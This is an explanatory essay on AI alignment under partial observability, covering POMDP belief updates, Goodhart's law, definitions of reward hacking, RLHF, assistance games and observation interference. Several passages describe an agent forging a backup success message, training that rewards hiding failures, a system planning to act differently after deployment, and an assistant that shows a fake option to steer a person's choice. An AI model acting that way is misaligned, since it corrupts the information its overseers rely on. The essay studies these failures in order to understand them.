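# AI alignment when people and agents see only part of the world

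## What the person, the agent and the tester can each see

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. Much of its theory starts with a person who wants something done, an AI agent that acts on the person's behalf, and a tester who checks the work. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as a program that manages files or a language model that operates a web browser. The person, the agent and the tester each see only part of what matters.

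The agent cannot see the intended goal, which is what the person wants achieved, as opposed to what they said, rated or measured. It has an instruction, perhaps some ratings and a record of past choices. It also cannot see the whole state, which is everything about the world that matters to the outcome, whether or not anyone sees it. It receives an observation, which is some part or trace of the state. Partial observability is the condition in which observations are not enough to determine the state.

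People also have only a partial view of the agent. A rater, a person whose judgements of an agent's behaviour help to train it, typically reads the final answer but not every command that led to it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT reading web pages that the user never sees before clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A tester, a person or body that examines an agent to draw conclusions about it, sees what the agent does in the test and has to infer its goal and how it will behave elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) mentions the worst case for a tester, a system that behaves as intended during training while planning to act differently after deployment.

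### The decision process

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected earlier work on it in operations research to artificial intelligence. Their running case is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. The model has six parts:

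- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(o | s′), the probability of observing o once the world is in s′. In general this can also depend on the action, a detail that matters below.

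The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can expect over time. Since it cannot look up the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states that fit its observations so far. After taking action a and observing o, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor in front then raises the weight of states in which the observation was likely and lowers the rest. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third. The robot starts with equal probability on each of the other three cells, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. After two attempts to move east without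 seeing the goal, the robot should assign probability 0.736 to the easternmost cell.

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. A best guess leaves out how uncertain the agent is, which matters because a lost agent should look for a landmark. The model treats gathering information as an action like any other. Stopping to ask takes time but yields information, and Kaelbling and colleagues compare this trade-off to calculating the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before acting.

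The hidden state can be something other than a place. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) treat a user's goals and beliefs as the hidden state and the user's text and clicks as observations of it. In an assistance game, where a person and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the person knows, the assistant forms beliefs about that function too. Zolnouri and Cayci also address the problem that whoever updates a belief normally has only an estimate of T and O. Errors in that estimate carry over into the belief, and then into any reward learned using it.

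### A backup and its message

One wrong value of O is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent backs up a disk every night, and the backup is intact with probability 0.9. The message "backup finished" always follows an intact backup and follows half of the corrupt ones. The disk's owner sees the message and nothing else. The belief that the backup is intact should then rise to

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947.

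If no message appears, the backup is certainly corrupt. The message appears on 95% of nights, so the owner's belief that the backup is good averages 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9, which matches the actual share of good backups. The owner can identify half of the corrupt backups from the missing message.

Now suppose the agent makes the message appear every time. It may have found that people complain less this way, or it may run a script that prints the line without waiting for the result, but the calculation is the same. The probability of the message after a corrupt backup rises from 0.5 to 1, and the correct belief becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. This is the same as before anyone looked at the screen, so the message carries no information. An owner who does not know of the change still believes 0.947 every night, because they calculate correctly from an outdated O. Lang and colleagues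 note that a person who knew the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and reasoned ideally would avoid this error, though they call that case unrealistic.

The owner could eventually grow suspicious because the message always appears. But an agent that leaves the message alone has a 0.36 probability of producing twenty messages in a row, and the probability of an unbroken run falls below one in twenty only after about sixty nights.

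| What the agent does | Nights with the message | Owner's average belief | Backups intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the backup, leaves the message alone | 95% | 0.90 | 90% |
| Runs the backup, forces the message | 100% | 0.947 | 90% |
| Skips the backup, forces the message | 100% | 0.947 | 0% |

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The owner's intended goal is an intact backup. The message is a proxy, a signal used in place of that goal. Ratings, test results and literal instructions are also proxies. As long as the agent leaves it alone, the message is a decent proxy, and its correlation with an intact backup is about 0.69. But if the owner starts to reward the agent for messages, the second and third rows of the table both score better than the first and score the same as each other, so the score doesn't favour the agent that still makes backups.

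This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for control purposes. Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms. The backup illustrates the causal one. An intact backup causes the message, so forcing the message does not make the backup intact, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Selecting by an imperfect measure also disappoints, even without tampering. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that is worse than its height suggested. Strong optimisation can also lead to unusual cases where the measure and the goal were never correlated. Finally, another agent may manipulate the measure. Demski and Garrabrant expect the last two mechanisms to appear mainly under heavy optimisation, so a proxy that has worked under light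 use may still fail later.

Language models trained on imperfect scores can follow this course. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but with superficial features once training reaches unfamiliar kinds of output. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example in a legal reasoning model. After training, the model's text was longer and had more citations and jargon, but its accuracy on 84 held-out items fell. Accuracy fell entirely because the model no longer gave answers in the required format, so it may well have kept its legal ability but stopped committing to an answer.

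In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and hackable otherwise. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no increase in it can lower the owner's total. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic, worth 1 to the owner, than for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

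The robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If an agent can also randomise freely, almost no proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. The proof is short if the agent can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose the coin chooses between a policy that is best under both measures and one that is worst under both. By changing the coin's weighting, the agent can reach any expected reward between the two. Any other policy therefore matches some weighting under the true reward and some weighting under the proxy. If these weightings differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which cannot happen if the proxy is unhackable. The weightings must therefore be the same, so the two measures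 rank all policies alike. A further argument covers agents that choose afresh at every step, and the result still holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy are considered. But for any finite list of distinct policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The definition is strict, as its inventors admit. It counts against a proxy any behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, even one that training is very unlikely to find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and proposes a threshold on the true reward. Its replacement, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, starts from a reference policy under which proxy and true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns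 less true reward than the reference policy. With the unaltered backup agent as the reference, skipping the backup counts as hacking, but forcing the message while still running the backup does not, because 90% of backups remain intact.

The second definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to train on a given signal, because it tests whether training leaves them worse off than before. However, it does not measure how much worse off they are. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism of the first definition, that knowing a proxy is hackable does not show whether the resulting policy does good, harm or catastrophic harm.

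### Choices and ratings as evidence

To learn from what people choose, researchers need a model of how choices relate to wants. The usual one treats people as Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and err more often when the options are close in value. For two options,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the value of an option to the person and β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the better option. With β = 1, a gap of one unit gives A 73% of the choices and a gap of three units gives it 95%. Errors thus become informative, since their frequency reveals the size of the gap. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula as the one that assumes least about a person beyond how far their choices fall short of the best on average.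 As a description of people it is wrong, and Lang and colleagues, who use it, say so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no assignment of values can reproduce. A single β also treats every mistake as noise, an objection that motivates *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), whereas some mistakes lean consistently one way.

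Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what raters prefer, and it usually relies on this formula, known there as the Bradley-Terry model. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which scores each response, so that the scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, commonly with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model; *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the steps formally. The procedure assumes that raters have a preference and that the comparison captures it, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that both hold only to varying degrees. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may favour an answer because it is long, or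 a wrong answer because it is confident. Random errors seem to do less harm. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels, and the scaling trend found with clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit. More data can average out that kind of noise, but it cannot correct a bias that most raters share or supply a fact that none of them can see. Raters who compare a night with the backup message to a night without it will tend to prefer the night with the message, and training on their ratings will favour the message regardless of how the agent produces it.

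### Theorems, experiments and incidents

The theorem on randomising agents holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Engineers can avoid it only by changing an assumption, for instance by limiting which policies the agent can adopt. The theorem does not show how often training arrives at a bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

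In an experiment, a researcher who builds the environment also writes the true reward, and can therefore measure the gap between it and the proxy, which nobody can measure directly in ordinary use. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues (2022), who constructed proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. That result is specific to those settings and proxies, and would be a poor estimate of the rate for an agent at work in a company's computer system.

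A single incident in a deployed system is enough to prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory. Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because nobody has counted the times when nothing went wrong, and often of its cause as well. Suppose the disk's owner tries to restore some files and finds that last night's backup is corrupt, although the success message appeared. This happens on 5% of nights if the agent leaves the message alone, and on 10% if it runs the backup and forces the message to appear. The discovery therefore doubles the odds that the agent forces the message, and an owner who had put them at 1 to 100 should now put them at 1 to 50. To become much more certain, the owner would have to read the script that prints the message.

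## Theory of inferring a goal from instructions and behaviour

An agent can treat the intended goal as one more hidden part of the state and form a belief about it with Bayes' rule. It needs a prior P(θ) over the possible goals θ, and a likelihood P(x | θ), which is the probability that a person with goal θ would say or do x. After observing x, the agent's posterior belief is

P(θ | x) ∝ P(x | θ) × P(θ)

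Suppose the disk's owner tells the agent to "delete the old backups". The owner may mean last year's backups (reading A) or the backups of a computer they no longer use (reading B), and the agent at first considers the two equally likely. It estimates that a person who means A would use these words 40% of the time, and that a person who means B would use them only 10% of the time, because they would usually mention the computer. The agent's probability for A therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

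Behaviour can serve as evidence in the same way, but the conclusion depends heavily on the likelihood. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east, and starts by walking east. Both destinations have an efficient route that begins this way, so a program that expects efficient walking can't tell which one the person is going to. But this person likes to reach the grocery through a park to the north. Suppose they start 10% of their grocery trips and 50% of their work trips by walking east. If both destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are going to work is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

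### From hidden goals to assistance games

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, turned this inference into a decision problem for an assistant. Their hidden-goal model is a POMDP in which the person's goal is the hidden state and the assistant can see the person's actions. They show that choosing the best assistance in this restricted model is PSPACE-complete, even when every action's effect is certain. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

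In the hidden-goal model the person is part of the environment and has no reason to teach the assistant anything. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. They named their model after inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward function from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of

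- a set of world states S, and a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the assistant's;
- a set Θ of possible goals, and one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for both players;
- a prior over starting states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, only the person learns the goal, θ. Both the person and the assistant then see the state and each other's actions. They receive the same reward, so the assistant has a reason to find out what θ is. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should bring them coffee without coming to want any itself. The goal is the only private information in the game, so the model doesn't cover cases where the assistant knows something the person doesn't.

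Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. Finding that pair means solving a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, which is difficult but much easier than the general problem, in which two players have separate private histories.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates teaching with a game in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make staples. But an assistant that expects people to work this way would learn only that θ is below 0.5. It would estimate θ at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9.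 If the person makes one of each, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned where the rewards lay on a grid by watching a demonstration. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot performed better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after ones that simply collected the most reward. It did best when it assumed the demonstrations contained moderate error. It learned nothing if it assumed they were pure noise, and assuming they were perfect left it unable to distinguish between the many reward functions that make the same path optimal. An algorithm produced all the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach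 this way.

An assistant that ignores the possibility that a person is teaching it may become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure that should end up as shape X or shape Y. At one point, X requires the next block to go at the side, while Y allows it at the side or on top. A robot that thinks the person acts as if alone expects a side block always under X and half the time under Y. If the robot initially gives X probability b, a side block raises that probability to 2b / (1 + b). Starting from 0.25, it reaches only 0.4, so the robot finishes Y. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of Y. When b starts below 1/3, the person has no move that leads to shape X, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

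The remedy is to build a robot that expects people to choose moves for what they communicate. A person who wanted Y would put the block on top, because that rules out X, so a block on the side must mean that the person wants X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies in games where goals and actions can be matched unambiguously.

This works less well if the person isn't trying to communicate. Suppose the person wants X in 25% of cases and Y in the rest. If they choose moves as signals, the new robot always builds the right shape, while the old one always builds Y and is right 75% of the time. If they instead pick at random between moves that suit their goal, the new robot builds the wrong shape in half of the cases where they want Y, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the new robot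 at least responds to the person, who can always get the shape they want by making the right move.

### Written rewards and the state of a room

A reward function that a designer writes down is also evidence about what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If r is the true reward and w the written one, then

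P(w | r) ∝ exp(β × V(w, r))

where V(w, r) is the true reward that an agent can expect to earn in that environment by optimising w. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work back from w to r.

The main example in *Inverse Reward Design* is a robot whose designer was thinking of grass and dirt paths, and wrote a reward that does not mention lava. In a world without lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it lead to the same behaviour, so the written reward gives no evidence about whether the designer wants the robot to avoid lava. A robot that took the reward literally would cross lava whenever that was the shortest way. A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants remains as uncertain about lava as before, and will go round it if it plans cautiously.

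The same reasoning helps with the backup message. Suppose the agent cannot forge a message when the owner decides to reward it for each one. The owner might write that reward whether they want intact backups or just messages. Once the agent can print the message itself, the two goals call for different behaviour, and the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. The agent must then rely on its prior, which should favour intact backups because few people want success messages for their own sake. This reasoning requires the agent to know which environment the designer had in mind.

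In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe how an agent can infer what a person wants from the state of the environment, before seeing the person do anything. People have usually been acting in a place for some time, so its present state reflects what they want. For each possible goal, the agent considers the histories that could have led to that state and how likely a person with that goal would have been to produce them.

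The best-known example is an unbroken vase in a room that someone has been crossing. Suppose there are two equally quick routes, and taking one of them knocks over the vase. A person who doesn't care about the vase picks a route at random, so the vase survives five crossings with probability 1/32. A person who cares always goes round it. If the agent starts at even odds and sees the vase intact after five crossings, it should believe with probability 32/33, about 0.97, that the person cares. If the vase had stood on a high shelf, it would have survived either way, and the agent would have learned nothing about whether the person cares. The agent therefore needs to know what would have happened if the person had made no effort, and roughly how long the person has been there.

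### When to ask and when to act

If the posterior leaves several goals plausible, the agent can act on its best guess or ask the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard rule from decision theory to language-model agents that can ask their users questions. For each possible answer, the agent works out how well it could do after hearing it. The value of the question is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the value of acting now. The agent asks the question when its value exceeds the burden of asking.

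Take the owner's instruction to delete the old backups, with probability 0.8 on reading A. Suppose that the right deletion earns 10, the wrong one loses 30 and a question costs 1. Acting on A now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

A truthful answer guarantees the right deletion, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the agent should ask. If the probability of A were 0.99, acting would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6, which is more than the 9 from asking, so the agent should act without asking.

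In general, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, G the gain from the right action, L the loss from the wrong one and c the cost of a question. Asking is better when

(1 − p) × (G + L) > c.

With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.975. If a wrong deletion did no harm, the threshold would fall to 0.9. A fixed confidence threshold therefore cannot suit every task, which is one of Dong and colleagues' objections to agents that use one.

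People sometimes answer wrongly, which makes asking less valuable. If the owner's answer is right 90% of the time, asking in the first case has a net value of 5, which is less than 9 but still more than 2.

When an agent can't ask a person what their goal is, it can still choose actions that suit more than one goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants for a game with doors, keys and gems. One picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considers possible. The other picks a goal at random, weighted by how likely it considers each one, and pursues it. The averaging assistant was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable. But in the one such problem where the program inferred the goal badly, the averaging assistant failed,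 while the random one sometimes helped.

### Separating goals from errors

All of these calculations need a likelihood. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing behaviour cannot supply it. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer can see only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows this policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

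Any reward function fits the policy π, because some planner turns that reward function into exactly this behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data on behaviour would not determine it uniquely. This ambiguity matters because the candidates include a reward function and its exact opposite, whereas a harmless ambiguity, such as whether every reward is doubled, does not affect which option is better.

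Suppose the disk's owner has never tested whether a backup can be restored. Most people would say that the owner wants the files to be safe and keeps putting off the test. The same behaviour fits several other explanations:

| Explanation | The owner's reward function | The owner's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastinator | Safe files are good, and chores are a nuisance | Mostly sensible, but puts off chores |
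| Rational maximiser | 1 for whatever the owner in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever the owner in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |

These explanations predict the same behaviour from the owner, but they imply different ways to help. Under the second, the owner is already doing everything right. Under the third, a helpful assistant would prevent every action the owner takes, and under the fourth it could do anything. Asking the owner doesn't show which explanation is right, because the owner's policy includes what they say. An owner who says "I want my files to be safe" could want them lost and consistently act and speak against that wish.

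Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent cannot rule out the odd explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits contains the policy π, since applying its planner to its reward function gives π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. The last three explanations in the table are just π with a few lines of code around it, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

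Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, but they offer this only as a conjecture. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on it, because negating both the planner and the reward function gives a pair that fits the behaviour equally well and is almost exactly as complex.

How close the two pairs are in simplicity depends on the programming language, and the result fails in a contrived one. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve a pair's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs took five bits, the original pair would be 32 times as probable as its opposite. Further observation would never increase that advantage, and another language could reverse it.

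### Assumptions about people

People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot justify. The Boltzmann-rational model contains one, since any positive β excludes both the perfect minimiser and the person with no preferences. Researchers can relax the model and still infer goals. For instance, *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats both the person's reward function and their biases as unknown, but describes each with a limited set of parameters.

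Another approach is to learn from people whose goals are known. Elhadad and colleagues train a separate model of behaviour for each candidate goal, using demonstrations labelled with that goal, and then check which model best fits a new path. In tests on a small grid with consistently biased paths, their method was almost always right, while an older method based on the assumption of efficient behaviour did little better than chance. With aimless turns added to the paths, six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of their method scored 0.84 out of 1 and the older method scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% visible, the older method scored slightly higher. All the paths came from simulated agents. The labels take the place of a normative assumption, because someone had to know the goals to write them.

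Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her move is the same either way, but her reasoning is different. An observer who could read the steps in her reasoning would still need to know what each one represented.

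False assumptions can make an agent confident and wrong. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to the owner wanting a backup test every night. Running the test is worth one unit more than skipping it if the owner wants it, and one unit less otherwise. If the agent assumes the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it expects the owner to skip the test on 27% of nights in the first case and 73% in the second. Each skipped night multiplies the odds that the owner doesn't want the test by about 2.7, so the agent is 97.8% sure of this after six skipped nights and 99.96% sure after ten. But an owner who wants the test and always puts it off until tomorrow would produce exactly the same evidence. With the stakes from the deletion example, the agent would stop asking after the sixth night, when the owner's answer could still have corrected it.

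More accurate assumptions about human error can lead an agent to take decisions away from people. If it correctly believes that a person often acts against their own interests, it can expect to do better by deciding for them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their model has no term for a person's self-determination that would count against this.

### What an efficient learner can guarantee

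Even when a person and an assistant share a reward and the person's rationality is not in doubt, they have to learn what their actions mean to each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well they can learn this over many rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins.

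Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for the person and the assistant whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight would have earned. If that pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee is about 0.57. This guarantee covers the worst case, and the players may do much better in an ordinary game. Halving the bound on any shortfall from the guarantee takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of actions into assistant policies, four times as many rounds are enough.

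The figure of 63% comes from a coverage problem. Suppose the person has k signals and the assistant attaches one reply to each. Each reply satisfies some of the possible preferences, and the players want k replies that together satisfy as many as possible. For example, say there are eight preferences, two signals and three possible replies. Reply A satisfies preferences 1 to 4, reply B satisfies 5 to 8, and reply C satisfies 3 to 6. A and B together satisfy all eight. A player who adds one reply at a time, always choosing one that satisfies the most new preferences, might start with C and end up satisfying only six.

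Each step of this method closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left. This bound is 1/4 for two signals and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The learning algorithms use a more elaborate method with the same guarantee.

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction for the coverage problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a better guarantee could solve Feige's hard cases by playing the matching assistance game. No such learner exists unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think RP = NP is false. The limit applies only to efficient algorithms. With five signals and ten replies, a computer can try all 100,000 assistant policies,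 but with fifty signals there are 10⁵⁰, which is too many to try.

The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on what the players do. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two signals, any pair of learners would fall short of the benchmark by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they played. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, so it never has to infer from behaviour alone whether it did well. The owner of the disk, who sees only a success message, could not give the assistant that reward.

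## Theory of assistance when both sides hold private information

In an ordinary assistance game, the person's goal is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. In practice, each side usually also knows something about the world that the other doesn't. An assistant may have read a log file that the person never opened, and the person may know which operating system the files are on. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies what an ideal assistant would do in this position. The assistant shares the person's reward function exactly, so if it hides anything, the reason can't be a conflict of interest.

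Their model, the partially observable assistance game, keeps the states, actions, goals and shared reward of an assistance game and adds

- a set of possible observations for each player;
- O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), the probability that the person observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A when their two actions have brought the world to state s′.

Each player chooses actions using only their own past observations and actions, except that the person also knows the goal. O depends on the assistant's action, so the assistant can affect what the person sees without changing anything else. Emmons and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs, which earn the highest expected reward of any pair.

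### Observation interference

An action interferes with the person's observations if another action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but leaves the person better informed. Emmons and colleagues compare signals using a test that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another if someone who receives the first could generate the second from it without knowing the state, but not the reverse. Forcing the "backup finished" message therefore counts as interference. An owner who gets the genuine message could reproduce the forced one by writing "backup finished" every night, but nobody could use the forced message to work out on which nights the genuine one would have been missing.

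An assistant that has seen nothing the person hasn't seen never needs to interfere with what the person sees, and may even take extra steps to inform them. Suppose it is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine that keeps no log by default. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should skip it and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person can run the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures. Lang and colleagues show that training on ratings can instead reward an assistant for hiding its failures.

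The general proof takes an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes and replaces each interfering action with the more informative one. The person then blurs each new observation until it is as vague as the old one, and acts as before, so the reward stays the same. To do this, the person has to know when the assistant would have interfered, which they can work out because the assistant has no observations of its own to act on.

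### Hiding options to pass on information

The argument fails when the assistant has private information. In another example, the person asks the computer to list the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the machine's other software. The assistant can see which versions are compatible but can't tell the person. It can only remove versions from the list. The person then installs one version from the list, and the payoff is 1 if that version is compatible and 0 otherwise.

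If four versions are available and only one is compatible, a person who sees the full list has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, that chance rises to 100%. Each removal counts as interference, because the full list is more informative about which versions are available. Yet every optimal policy pair in this game involves removing versions. The person doesn't need to know about the removals and can choose as if the list were complete.

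Emmons and colleagues prove that, in any partially observable assistance game, the assistant has no need to interfere if it can send the person messages without penalty and the messages can hold everything it has observed. It could then leave the list alone and say which versions are compatible. But they doubt that the proof settles the matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

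The result is compatible with the classic theorem of decision theory that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, once the assistant's whole policy is taken into account. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions will work, which they could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define a policy as interfering if another policy would have the same effects on state and reward but leave a person who knows the assistant's policy better informed. They prove that every game has an optimal policy pair without this kind of interference. The proof again replaces the assistant's behaviour with more informative behaviour and lets the person blur what they see. To ensure that this process ends, they choose an optimal policy pair that leaves the person with the least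 uncertainty about the state.

A person who knows the assistant's policy can treat the assistant as part of the environment and apply Bayes' rule as usual, so their beliefs stay calibrated. Of the things they consider 90% likely, 90% turn out to be true. Interference leaves their beliefs less certain but still calibrated, which is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. Their result also holds if the person has only a calibrated prior over the policies the assistant might follow, but a user of a commercial language model is unlikely to have even that.

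### Distorting a choice to learn a preference

Interference can also help an assistant learn what the person wants. Suppose a person picks one of two computers in a cluster for a job, and the assistant will later pick a computer for another of the person's jobs. The person cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. In the first choice, both computers use CPUs, one from each manufacturer, but the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine.

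The right manufacturer is worth 1 today and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. Suppose the two preferences are independent and each has two equally likely values. If the assistant shows the true options, the person picks their favourite manufacturer and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about their GPU preference and has to guess later, which earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it shows a false GPU machine, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer. They get the right manufacturer only half the time, but the assistant always chooses the right type later, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

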